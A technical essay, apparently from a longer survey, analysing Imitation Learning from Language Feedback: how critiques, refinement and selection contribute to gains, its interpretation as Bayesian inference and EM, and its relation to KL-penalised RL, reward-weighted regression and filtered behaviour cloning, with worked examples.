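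How much of the gain came from each step also depends on the study. In the 2022 workshop paper, rewriting without a critique gained nothing (a 50.3% win rate), while adding a critique raised the win rate to 60.5% and selection raised it to 67.0%. The final figures are close to those of 2023, but the critique accounted for far more of the gain in 2022. In that study the researchers both wrote the critiques and judged the results, and the prompts were also different. Neither study alone shows precisely how much critiques contribute.

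The effect of selection can't be cleanly separated from that of the critique, because the selection score measures whether a refinement follows the critique. A direct test would pick the best of five rewrites made without a critique. Length may also account for some of the gains. On another set of posts, evaluators preferred the longest of five refinements to a random one 65% of the time.

The check on the critique's main point gives a much clearer result. Reading the critique raised the share of summaries that fixed it by 18.8 points, about six standard errors. Even without the critique, the refiner fixed the point 30.8% of the time, presumably because some faults are obvious. The extra fixes improved the win rate by only 4.5 points, so fixing the fault an annotator considered most important often didn't change which summary evaluators preferred. (Scheurer and colleagues remark that the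 human summaries fixed the point most often although their writers weren't given the critique. But the same annotator wrote both.)

Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of critiques mattered by shuffling them, so that untrained CodeGen-Mono tried to repair each program using a critique of a different one. Pass@10 fell from 13.8% to 4.0%, and pass@1 from 2.0% to 0.4%, so the refiner was using the content of the critiques. But the test doesn't measure how much a critique helps compared with having none, because a critique of the wrong program can mislead the refiner.

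After training on human repairs, the refiner had a pass@10 of 47% on the 128 tasks used to create the policy's training data. The researchers compare this with 0% for the policy's own attempts, but that figure is zero because they kept only tasks the policy had failed in all 30 attempts. Another 30 attempts would probably have solved a few.

The refiner must also be able to follow a critique. Scheurer and colleagues asked models to delete up to three named words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 did this correctly 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%, so they used only the largest models for summaries.

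A later experiment suggests that even a very short critique can help. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) took questions that models had failed on all four attempts after reinforcement learning, and prompted the models to revise their answers using one of three kinds of critique. All three kinds led to some correct answers and worked better than spontaneous self-reflection. One kind stated only whether the answer was right or wrong, so part of a critique's value may come from telling the model that its answer needs fixing. The 2023 summarisation study would have counted some of that value as a gain from rewriting, because its prompt without a critique still asked for a summary "better than the given summary".

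The shares of 9.4, 4.5 and 5.2 points describe the refinements used as training data. They may not carry over to the trained policy, because neither 2023 study trained a policy on rewrites made without critiques.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

The human summaries were clearly better than the refinements, with a win rate over first attempts of 83.2%, compared with 69.1% for the refinements. Yet fine-tuning on the human summaries produced a model no better than ILF's. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements were easier to learn because they were closer to what GPT-3 already wrote. To test this, they measured GPT-3's loss on each dataset before fine-tuning, and then the KL divergence between GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning.

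| Training data | Untrained GPT-3's loss on the data | KL(GPT-3, π) | KL(π, GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Refinements | 1.37 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Human summaries | 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The losses support the first half of the explanation. The refinements' loss of 1.37 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.25, and the human summaries' loss of 1.61 to about 0.20, so GPT-3 predicted the refinements better. But predictability can't be sufficient, because the first attempts were even more predictable and the policy trained on them had the lowest win rate of the three.

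The second half, that the model learned the refinements better, has weaker support. The researchers point out that the ILF policy had a lower loss on new refinements than the human-trained policy had on new human summaries. However, this loss is a cross-entropy, which also rises with the variety of the summaries, so the lower loss may only mean that the refinements are less varied. For example, if people chose evenly among four good summaries of a post and the refiner chose evenly between two, a perfect imitator would have a loss of 1.39 on the human summaries and 0.69 on the refinements.

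The KL figures are more puzzling. Training on refinements changed the model about twice as much as training on human summaries by KL(π, GPT-3), and five times as much by KL(GPT-3, π), though it should have changed the model less if refinements are close to GPT-3's own writing. (The paper's discussion ranks the model trained on human summaries second for change, but its own figures put that model last.) Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the larger change may partly explain ILF's higher win rate. But training on the first attempts doesn't fit that pattern, since it also changed the model more than training on human summaries did and produced a lower win rate.

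The measurement may be the problem. The researchers sampled 2,000 texts of 64 tokens without giving the models a Reddit post or any other prompt. The KL figures therefore describe changes in unprompted writing, which might change little even if a model's summaries change. A mistake in the settings may also have affected the figures. In the runs with 1,000 examples, the human-trained model learned to predict the prompts, at a low weight, as well as the summaries, while the other two learned only the summaries. If the KL figures come from those runs, they partly reflect this difference, which would be likely to show up in unprompted writing.

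For programs, Chen and colleagues compared perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. The reference solutions included more programs with a perplexity above 100 than the refinements or the human repairs did, although the three distributions looked similar overall. This fits the pass rates. The refinements and human repairs both started from CodeGen-Mono's own faulty programs, and fine-tuning on either improved the model more than fine-tuning on solutions written from scratch.

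The journal article adds a comparison of refiners, all using human critiques. Refinements from the tuned CodeGen-Mono gave a pass@1 of 36%, those from GPT-3.5 gave 34% and those from GPT-4 gave 32%. GPT-4, the best of the three at programming, was the least useful refiner, as closeness would predict, but each gap is only two tasks out of 100. These differences are too small to support a ranking, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as comparable.

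Training on InstructGPT's repairs, which also started from CodeGen-Mono's programs, gave a pass@1 of 19% or 25%, no better than no training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the critiques. In a sample of 50 from each source, InstructGPT's critiques addressed 1.1 bugs on average, compared with 1.8 for the human ones, and some contained only praise for the faulty code. But the policy's training data doesn't include the critiques, and the unit tests filter out incorrect repairs. A bad critique can therefore affect the policy only by changing which correct programs the refiner writes and how many tasks it solves. Because InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the repairs, the experiment can't show which of the two caused the poor result.

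One later method keeps refinements close to the policy by having the policy write them. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes a draft, receives a reward and a critique from a judge, and writes a second version after seeing the critique. Training uses both versions and teaches the model to do without the critique. The method uses reinforcement learning, adjusting the model based on how each output's reward compares with others in its group, so it is related to ILF but does not replicate it.

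### What the formal reading explains

The formal reading predicts that critiques move the refinements towards high-reward outputs and that selection moves them further, and the summarisation study found both effects. It also explains why adding best-of-64 to ILF helped, since this amounts to a second round of tilting with a different score. However, the informal view that better examples make better models predicts the same results.

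The formal reading is less help with the comparison between human summaries and refinements, because it describes the policy that training would reach with enough data. A policy that perfectly imitated human summaries would have a 50% win rate against them. After 5,000 examples, the actual policy's win rate was 28.9% in one evaluation and 35.4% in the other. When a policy is this far from the limit, how easily it learns from a dataset can matter as much as the dataset's quality, and the formal reading has no term for ease of learning.

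The code results raise the same difficulty. With the unit tests as the reward, the target does not favour a correct refinement over a reference solution, yet training on refinements gave a pass@1 of 36% and training on reference solutions gave 22%. The refinements and the human repairs are the closest to a matched pair, since both are correct and both began as the policy's own failed programs. Training on them gave pass@1 scores three points apart and the same pass@10, which is roughly what one would expect if correctness and closeness to the policy's own output together accounted for most of the gain.

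## Is it Bayesian inference, and does repeating it keep improving the model?

One round of ILF can be described as Bayesian inference if the starting distribution comes from the refinements rather than the policy. Scheurer and colleagues also present the repeated algorithm as expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure in which no round can make the model worse. ILF lacks that guarantee because it replaces one of the steps the guarantee depends on. The replacement is also why the method works, since critiques lead to answers the policy would rarely have written. Repeated ILF can therefore improve a policy faster than EM would, but it can also stall or make the policy worse. The few experiments with several rounds gave mixed results.

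### The variational derivation

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, multiplies it by how well each possibility accounts for some evidence, and rescales the result into a posterior. In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues take as evidence a yes/no variable meaning "this output is good". Let g(x, y) be the probability that output y is a good answer to prompt x. The policy's overall chance of producing a good output is then

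G(π) = Σ π(y | x) · g(x, y), summed over all outputs y

The aim is to maximise log G, averaged over prompts. The researchers model g as proportional to exp(R/T). In the example with four summaries, at T = 0.5, we can scale g so that the best summaries are certain to be good. Then g is 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C and D, and the untrained policy has G = 0.27.

The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximise directly. The derivation therefore introduces a second distribution over outputs, s, and works with a lower bound:

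log G(π) ≥ F(π, s) = Σ s(y | x) · log( π(y | x) · g(x, y) / s(y | x) )

This is the *evidence lower bound*. It holds for any s, and it falls short of log G by exactly KL(s, s*), where

s*(y | x) = π(y | x) · g(x, y) / G(π)

The distribution s* is the posterior. It describes what the policy's outputs look like if we keep only the good ones.

EM alternates between an E-step, which holds the policy fixed and chooses s to raise the bound, and an M-step, which holds s fixed and changes the policy. The best choice in the E-step is s*, which closes the gap. The policy appears in the bound only through log π(y | x), so the M-step minimises −Σ s(y | x) log π(y | x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on samples from s.

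The guarantee follows from the order of the steps. After an exact E-step, the bound equals log G for the current policy. The M-step raises the bound or leaves it alone, and log G for the new policy is at least as high as the bound, so G can't fall. In the example, three exact rounds take G from 0.27 to 0.52, 0.80 and 0.93. (Each round multiplies the policy by g again, so the reward weights compound.)

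### The gap in the E-step

ILF samples refinements and selects among them, which gives the fitted distribution derived earlier. In the present notation, this distribution is s_ILF ∝ q · g, whereas the exact E-step uses s* ∝ π · g. The two agree only if refinements, before selection, have the same distribution as the policy's own outputs, which would mean the critiques had no effect.

The table compares three choices of s in the example. The last row uses the favourable case from earlier, with many refinements per prompt and comparisons across critiques.

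| Distribution used for training | Lower bound before fine-tuning | G after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own outputs | −1.60 | 0.27 |
| Exact E-step, s* | −1.32 | 0.52 |
| Selected refinements, s_ILF | −1.85 | 0.85 |

Refinement fails as an E-step here because it leaves the bound lower than using the policy's own outputs would. The bound penalises any s that differs from what the policy already produces, and C makes up 77% of the selected refinements but only 8% of the policy's outputs. Even so, the resulting policy is much better than the one from exact EM.

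Without the guarantee, a round of perfect fine-tuning helps exactly when the selected refinements are good more often than the policy's own outputs, because the new policy is then s_ILF itself. Scheurer and colleagues argue informally that the refinements should meet this condition because the first attempts are already reasonable, the critiques are informative, and selection favours refinements that follow them. In the first round, their evaluators preferred the selected refinements to the first attempts. But the condition becomes harder to meet as the policy improves. If the policy in the example had already reached G = 0.93, training on the same refinements would lower G to 0.85.

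If we treat the whole procedure (attempt, critique and rewrite) as the model, we recover a true EM algorithm, and the formula for s_ILF is an exact posterior. However, the matching M-step would train the policy to write first attempts that lead to good rewrites, and the refiner to rewrite them well. ILF instead aims to train the policy to write the final answer directly.

### The parallel with reinforcement learning

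Scheurer and colleagues connect their derivation to an earlier result about RLHF. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual objective, which rewards the policy for good outputs and penalises it for moving away from the pretrained model π0:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) − T · KL(π, π0)

A little algebra turns this into

J(π) = T · log Z − T · KL(π, p*), where p*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / T) / Z

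Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from p*. p* is a posterior with the pretrained model as prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. In the example at T = 0.5, the untrained policy has J = 0.20 and the posterior has the maximum J, 0.34. A policy that produced only C and D, in the ratio 80 to 20, would get the highest possible reward but have J = −0.15.

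Korbak and colleagues use the result to explain why the penalty is needed. Maximising reward alone gives a policy that produces only the top-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is a whole distribution that keeps some of the pretrained model's variety. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain everything. For example, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which the theory doesn't predict. The theory also offers little help in choosing training settings.

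ILF differs from this result in two ways. In KL-penalised reinforcement learning the pretrained model is the prior, whereas in ILF the refinements take that role. Reinforcement learning also minimises reverse KL, while fine-tuning on samples minimises forward KL. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats RLHF as one special case of matching a target distribution. ILF is another special case, so it is fair to call the two methods related, but they don't approximate the same posterior.

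Both derivations come from the *control as inference* framework. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step in an agent's series of actions a yes/no variable meaning "this step was optimal", with probability exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which can be arranged by subtracting the maximum reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal weights each sequence of actions by the exponential of its total reward. The corresponding lower bound is the expected reward plus the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are.

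Levine points out that conditioning on success changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions, so a gamble that usually fails can look like a good plan. Because the agent can't control chance events, the remedy is to hold the environment fixed and let only the policy change. ILF similarly draws the first attempt and critique without regard to the outcome and selects only among the refinements that follow. This restriction has little purpose in ILF, because a policy that has learned a good summary no longer needs the lucky critique that produced it. ILF could therefore benefit from comparing refinements across critiques.

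Researchers still use the equivalence to design algorithms. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples from the posterior without changing the language model. The method runs several copies of an agent on the same task, then repeatedly drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones according to importance weights. A small, separately trained model estimates these weights. With enough runs, the method outperformed GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each output against others for the same prompt. Hwang and colleagues can keep the weights because they sample from the prior itself, so its probability cancels from the ratio and leaves only the reward. ILF's samples come from a refiner whose probabilities don't cancel, which is why Scheurer and colleagues had to assume them constant.

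### A posterior about what?

Nobody observes the variable "good". The researchers chose the formula for its probability, so it is doubtful whether the result should be called a posterior. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) raise this objection to control as inference in general in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They argue that its "posterior" is usually not closely related to the actual probability that an action is best, given what the agent knows.

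Their example is a choice among N actions. The first gives a reward of 1 for certain, the second gives either +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The second action has a 50% chance of being the best, and trying it once would reveal whether it is. But control as inference uses only its average reward, which is zero. With ten actions, the framework gives it a probability of about 4% at T = 1 and less than 0.1% at T = 0.2. An agent acting on these probabilities would rarely try the second action, even though it is the only one worth investigating.

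The summarisation study has a similar problem. Its reward is the judge's probability of answering "Yes". The derivation exponentiates this score and lets T approach zero, so a refinement scoring 0.9 gets all the weight over one scoring 0.6. Using the score directly as g would weight them 1.5 to 1. Taking the limit is a sensible way to select the highest-scoring refinement, but it isn't how one would update on a judge whose answer is uncertain and may be wrong. Unit tests come closer to Bayesian inference, because we observe whether a program passes.

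A defender can reply that the variable is unnecessary. Levine shows that we can delete it and multiply the distribution by exp(reward) directly, with identical results. The prior times the reward factor, normalized, is a well-defined distribution whether or not anyone accepts the interpretation in terms of goodness. It also makes the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the prior, which is a reason to want it. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the probabilities can serve as dummy variables in some algorithms.

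I find no conflict between the two positions once we separate the mathematics from the name. 

The reward-tilted distribution is a legitimate target, but its probabilities don't measure how confident anyone should be that an output is good.

### Where repetition stops

If fine-tuning works perfectly, each round replaces the policy with the distribution of its selected refinements. The policy therefore stops changing when criticism, rewriting and selection together leave its distribution of outputs unchanged. With exact EM, this happens only when all the outputs the policy still produces are equally good. ILF can stop changing the policy much earlier, for instance because the critic misses the remaining faults or the refiner can't repair them.

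Improvement can also stop because rewriting spoils some sound outputs. Suppose every output is either sound or faulty, and after selection each round repairs half of the faulty outputs but spoils 5% of the sound ones. A policy that starts with 30% sound outputs goes to 64%, 79% and 85%, and levels off at 91%. A policy that starts at 95% gets worse. In general, if a round repairs a share a of faulty outputs and spoils a share b of sound ones, the share of sound outputs settles at a / (a + b). This limit may also drop as training goes on, because the faults that survive several rounds are likely to be hard to repair, which lowers a.

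The test filters in the code version of ILF give some protection against this, since they keep b, as measured by the tests, at zero within the training set. Fine-tuning on the repaired tasks could still worsen the policy's answers to other tasks.

### Several rounds of ILF

Scheurer and colleagues tried up to three rounds of summarisation, each with 100 new refinements. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 first-round refinements, used the resulting model to summarise 100 more posts, and collected human critiques of those summaries. OpenAI's instruction-tuned model again wrote the refinements, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 hadn't been trained to follow instructions. They then trained the fine-tuned model further on the selected refinements.

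The researchers fine-tuned the comparison models on the same number of refinements, all from the first round. They trained some in two stages of 100 refinements each, and others on all the refinements at once, starting from the original GPT-3. They also fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the pooled refinements from every round. Evaluators compared summaries of the test posts, and each win rate has a standard error of 1.9 points.

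| Model | Comparison model, trained on first-round refinements only | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds in sequence | 200, in two stages | 53.2% |
| Two rounds in sequence | 200, all at once | 49.4% |
| Three rounds in sequence | 300, all at once | 50.9% |
| Two rounds pooled | 200, all at once | 48.9% |
| Three rounds pooled | 300, all at once | 55.6% |

The published algorithm, which trains in sequence, shows no gain over using the same number of critiques in a single round. Its 53.2% win rate was against a model also trained in stages, and is only 1.7 standard errors above 50%. The only clear result is the 55.6% win rate for three pooled rounds, which is 2.9 standard errors above 50% and unlikely to be chance even given that it is the largest of five results.

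Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the later refinements were better, but that training on them in sequence made the model forget what it had learned earlier (*catastrophic forgetting*). That would explain why pooling helped with three rounds but, as they acknowledge, not why it failed with two. The training settings also differed between the two approaches. The researchers tuned them separately for the models trained on 200 and 300 refinements at once, but used the settings for 100 refinements when training in sequence.

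The set-up also gave the second round a poor start. After training on only 100 refinements, the model was no better than the instruction-tuned model that wrote the first-round attempts, so the summaries to be corrected in the second round were, if anything, slightly worse. The second round's advantage was that its critiques addressed the trained model's own mistakes. Because the refiner stayed the same throughout, only the first attempts could improve from round to round. A fairer test would use enough data for the first-round model to beat the original, and would pool the data before each new round. The researchers proposed pooling as future work.

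### Training the teacher as well

If the E-step is the weak point, one remedy is to train the model that performs it. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) does this with a critique-conditioned teacher. The teacher and policy are the same network and differ only in that the teacher's prompt includes the critique. The teacher reads the policy's answer, rather than writing a new one, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. The policy learns to match these probabilities.

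Each cycle of Variational Policy Distillation (VPD) runs as follows.

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. A checker marks each one right or wrong, and each receives a critique, such as an error message from a failed test.
2. In the E-step, the teacher learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. For each answer, Li and colleagues compute β · log( teacher(y | x, f) / π(y | x) ), where β plays the role of T. Training pushes this number up for right answers and down for wrong ones.
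3. In the M-step, the policy learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along its own answers. The main experiments use five of these updates for every E-step.

The E-step targets the current policy multiplied by exp(R/β). This is the posterior that EM requires, and ILF never targets it. The M-step differs from EM's because it minimises reverse KL instead of forward KL.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), an earlier method with the same kind of teacher but no E-step, is the natural comparison. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and average accuracy on four science subjects. The GRPO models learned only from whether their answers were right or wrong.

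| Task and starting model | Before training | GRPO | SDPO (untrained teacher) | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 28.05% | 45.61% | 47.33% | 49.62% |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.64% | 69.81% | 66.34% | 74.34% |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 47.90% | 73.11% | 74.44% | 77.15% |
| Science, OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 27.74% | 65.71% | 66.07% | 70.80% |

VPD has the highest score in every row, though its lead over SDPO on code is only 2.3 points and there are no error bars. Part of the lead could come from the right-or-wrong marks, which SDPO doesn't use as rewards. To check this, Li and colleagues also trained models on the SDPO and GRPO losses together. The best combination reached 47.52% on LiveCodeBench, so simply adding the marks doesn't account for the gain. The E-step also changes the policy directly, because the teacher and the policy share all their weights, so some of the benefit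 may not come through the teacher.

During training on code, the gap between the teacher's scores for right and wrong answers shrank under SDPO and grew under VPD. This fits the explanation that an untrained teacher's corrections become less useful as the policy learns from them. The frequency of the E-step also matters. On science, Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.34% with one E-step for every five policy updates, 70.21% with one for every update, and 69.27% with one for every ten. The E-step added 30% to 55% to the running time.

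Li and colleagues use the current policy, updated every cycle, as the prior in the E-step. When they instead fixed the prior at the initial model, accuracy fell (from 81.88% to 76.34% in chemistry) and training became less stable. This result favours EM, which always starts from the current policy, over the approach of Korbak and colleagues, which approximates a single posterior with the pretrained model as its prior.

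With a moving prior, however, repeated cycles may not keep improving the penalised objective J. Li and colleagues state that J never falls from one cycle to the next if both steps reach their optimum. But their proof treats an average over the policy's outputs as constant while the policy changes, and it uses a moving prior in one step and a fixed one in the other. If J measures divergence from the initial model, the four summaries are a counterexample. At T = 0.5, two perfect cycles raise the average reward from 0.20 to 0.51 and then 0.81, but J goes from 0.20 to 0.34 and back to 0.20. J falls in the second cycle because the penalty for drifting from the initial model grows by more than the average reward does.

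The method also fails in two settings where plain reinforcement learning succeeds. The first is training a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. With Qwen3-4B-Base on the science questions, SDPO fell to 0% within a few steps. VPD lasted longer but averaged only 63.95%, against 74.49% for GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that a base model can't properly use a critique in its prompt, so the teacher's probabilities are misleading from the start.

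The second is competition mathematics, where the "critique" was a correct solution that the model itself had written to the same problem. SDPO collapsed again and VPD only delayed the collapse, while GRPO reached 83.8% on the Math500 test with Qwen3-8B. They argue that a derivation has to be right at every step, and that imitating an imprecise teacher token by token makes the policy less likely to find its own solution. In both settings the teacher's guidance was worse than the policy's own answers, and the M-step trains the policy to imitate the teacher whether its guidance is good or bad.

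## How does it compare with reward-weighted regression and filtered behaviour cloning?

Like ILF, reward-weighted regression and filtered behaviour cloning train a policy by imitating some outputs more than others. They weight outputs that come from the policy itself or from a fixed collection. In ILF, a refiner writes the outputs, so the policy can train on answers it would almost never have produced. However, ILF lacks the guarantee of steady improvement that comes with reweighting the policy's own outputs.

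### One template

All of these methods maximise the same kind of sum:

Σ q(y | x) · w(x, y) · log π(y | x), over all outputs y

Here q is the distribution that produces the outputs, and w is the weight each output receives. In practice, the sum is estimated by averaging over samples from q. If the policy can represent any distribution, the best fit is proportional to q(y | x) · w(x, y).

| Method | Source of outputs, q | Weight, w |
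|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | The current policy | R, or exp(R/T) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The current policy and earlier versions of it | exp((R − V)/T), where V is the average reward for the prompt |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Any collection of outputs | 1 if accepted, 0 if not |
| ILF | The refiner | 1 for the selected refinement, 0 for the others |

Only the product of q and w matters, so doubling an output's frequency in the source has the same effect as doubling its weight.

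### Reward-weighted regression

The oldest version uses the reward itself as the weight. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Dayan and Hinton analysed a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989. By treating it as a form of EM, they proved that under certain conditions it always raises the average reward, even when it changes the policy's parameters a lot. Peters and Schaal generalised it for controlling robots in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007), which gave the method its name.

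When the source is the current policy and the weight is R, the template gives

new π(y | x) = π(y | x) · R(x, y) / (average reward under π)

In the example with four summaries, the rewards are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the untrained policy's average reward is 0.20. One round gives A a probability of 0, B 0.50, C 0.40 and D 0.10, which raises the average reward to 0.75. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) links the size of this improvement to the variance of the rewards. For a single answer, the gain equals the variance divided by the average, so it can't be negative. Here it is 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55.

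Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best possible one if it can represent any distribution and the rewards are positive. Steady improvement alone doesn't guarantee this. Their proof covers weighting by R but not by exp(R/T). They also disprove Peters and Schaal's claim that applying a certain class of increasing transformations to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

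Transforming rewards can favour a worse output when the rewards are random. Suppose one output scores 0 or 1 with equal probability and another always scores 0.6. The second has the higher average reward, but at T = 0.5 the average of exp(R/T) is 4.2 for the first and 3.3 for the second, so exponential weighting favours the first. This could happen with a judge whose scores for the same text vary, but not when each text has a fixed score, as a program does under unit tests.

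Exponential weights have the advantage that adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect them. With R as the weight, adding 1 to all four rewards would cut the first round's improvement from 0.55 to 0.09.

### Subtracting a baseline

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from a different question: how much can a policy improve on the one that produced the data without moving far from it? They maximise the average improvement while limiting KL(π, μ), where μ is the policy that produced the data. The solution is

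π*(y | x) proportional to μ(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − V(x)) / T)

V(x) is the average reward that μ earns on prompt x, and R − V is the *advantage*. Fitting a network to π* by forward KL gives the template with exp((R − V)/T) as the weight. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because the exponential is occasionally large enough to disrupt training.

Subtracting V was crucial in their experiments, which trained simulated robots and animated characters. V multiplies every weight for a given prompt by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative weights of that prompt's answers, but it does change how much different prompts count. Without V, at T = 0.5, an answer to an easy prompt with a reward of 1 has a weight of 7.4, while an answer to a hard prompt with a reward of 0 has a weight of 1. Easy prompts then dominate the training of the shared network. ILF avoids this problem more simply,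 by storing one refinement per prompt and weighting them all equally.

Peng and colleagues also keep outputs from earlier policies and train on them. This makes better use of the data but slows the sharpening. If half the outputs in the second round came from the original policy, the average reward in the example would reach 0.71 instead of 0.81.

### Filtered behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, and the filtered version copies only the records that pass some test. Filtering can make a large difference when the records vary in quality. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) includes both versions among the baselines for its own method. On one set of recordings from a simulated one-legged robot, copying everything gives a score of 18.1, while copying the best 10% gives 75.9. On recordings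 of a two-legged walker, filtering raises the score from 26.0 to 62.5. The code version of ILF also filters its refinements, keeping those that pass unit tests.

### What repetition does

Each round of reward-weighted regression multiplies the policy by the weights again. With exponential weights, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y | x) proportional to π0(y | x) · exp(k · R(x, y) / T)

So k rounds at temperature T have the same effect as one round at T/k. This procedure is exact EM, and ILF departs from it. At T = 0.5, exact EM changes the four summaries as follows.

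| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.572 | 0.143 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 0.716 | 0.179 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1 |

The temperature therefore sets how fast the policy sharpens but not where it stops. The policy settles at the target for T = 0.5 only if training stops after one round or keeps using the original policy as the base.

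A perfect filter changes the model only in the first round. If it accepts only C and D, that round gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the second round every output passes, so all the weights are 1 and nothing changes. A filter that also accepted B would leave the average reward at only 0.67, and repeating it would never remove B.

Repeated filtering often helps in practice, and the gains must come from generalisation across prompts. Suppose a policy solves 60 of 100 programming tasks some of the time. A policy that could represent any distribution would learn to solve those 60 every time and learn nothing about the other 40, for which it has no accepted programs. A real network might learn a habit from those 60 tasks, such as checking for negative numbers, and use it to solve ten more. The second round would then have 70 tasks to learn from.

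Filtering also works when success is partly random, and is then equivalent to reward-weighted regression with the probability of success as the reward. Qin and Springenberg describe an agent that chooses between a left lever that pays out half the time and a right lever that always pays out. If the agent starts by pulling each equally often, copying only the successful pulls gives a policy that chooses the right lever two-thirds of the time and has an average reward of 5/6. They attribute the shortfall to the method's inability to learn from failures. Drawing fresh samples from the new policy and filtering again would also fix it, because each further round doubles the odds of choosing the right lever, which raises the average reward to 0.90 and then 0.94.

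### A lower bound on average reward

Filtered imitation looks like a crude substitute for reinforcement learning, but it has a formal connection to it. Let M(π) be the policy's average reward on a prompt, and let z(y) = π(y | x) / q(y | x). If the source can produce everything the policy can, then

M(π) = Σ q(y | x) · z(y) · R(x, y)

For any positive number, z ≥ 1 + log z. If no reward is negative, it follows that

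M(π) ≥ Σ q(y | x) · R(x, y) · (1 + log z(y)) = Σ q(y | x) · R(x, y) · log π(y | x) + constant

The constant depends on q and R but not on the policy. The other term is the template with w = R, so reward-weighted imitation raises a lower bound on the average reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, reward-weighted imitation is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted outputs.

The inequality holds with equality only at z = 1. The bound is therefore exact when the policy matches the source on every output that earns a reward, and it loosens as the two diverge. The table compares the bound with the true average reward before and after one perfect round of training with w = R.

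| Source of outputs | Bound before | True value before | Bound after | True value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own outputs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Refinements | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Qin and Springenberg describe the case in the first row. The policy starts as the source of the data, so the bound is exact at first and loosens during training. When a refiner is the source, the bound starts out negative, which makes it useless because an average of rewards between 0 and 1 can't be negative. It tightens as the policy learns to write what the refiner writes.

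For whole texts the initial gap would be much larger. If the refiner assigned each token of a 48-token summary twice the probability that the policy did, log z for that summary would be −33. While the gap is this large, a small training step can raise the bound without raising the average reward. If the policy's own outputs are the source instead, the first step is identical to that of reinforcement learning.

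The bound still guarantees that perfect ILF-style reward-weighted training on refinements produces a policy at least as good as the average refinement before selection. Setting π = q makes the bound equal to the refinements' average reward, 0.65 in the example, so a policy that maximises the bound must earn at least that much. This guarantees an improvement over the old policy only if the refinements' average reward is higher than the old policy's.

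### Attempts to tighten the bound

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 keep the data fixed and change the weights. In importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), Qin and Springenberg multiply each accepted output's weight by π_k(y | x) / q(y | x), where π_k is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. Without limits on the weights, this would be reward-weighted regression again, because weighting old samples by π_k / q has the same average effect as drawing new ones from π_k. It does find the right policy in the two-lever example. The ratios can become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg restrict them.

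In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 worked solutions written by a Gemini model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% against 60.6%. The two methods scored about the same on the MATH500 test.

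Qin and Springenberg couldn't calculate q either, the same problem as in ILF. They had no access to Gemini's probabilities, so they used the probabilities from their own model before training. The resulting weight measures how much more likely a solution has become since training began, so it emphasises whatever the model is already learning. This may be a useful heuristic, but it isn't the weight that the derivation requires.

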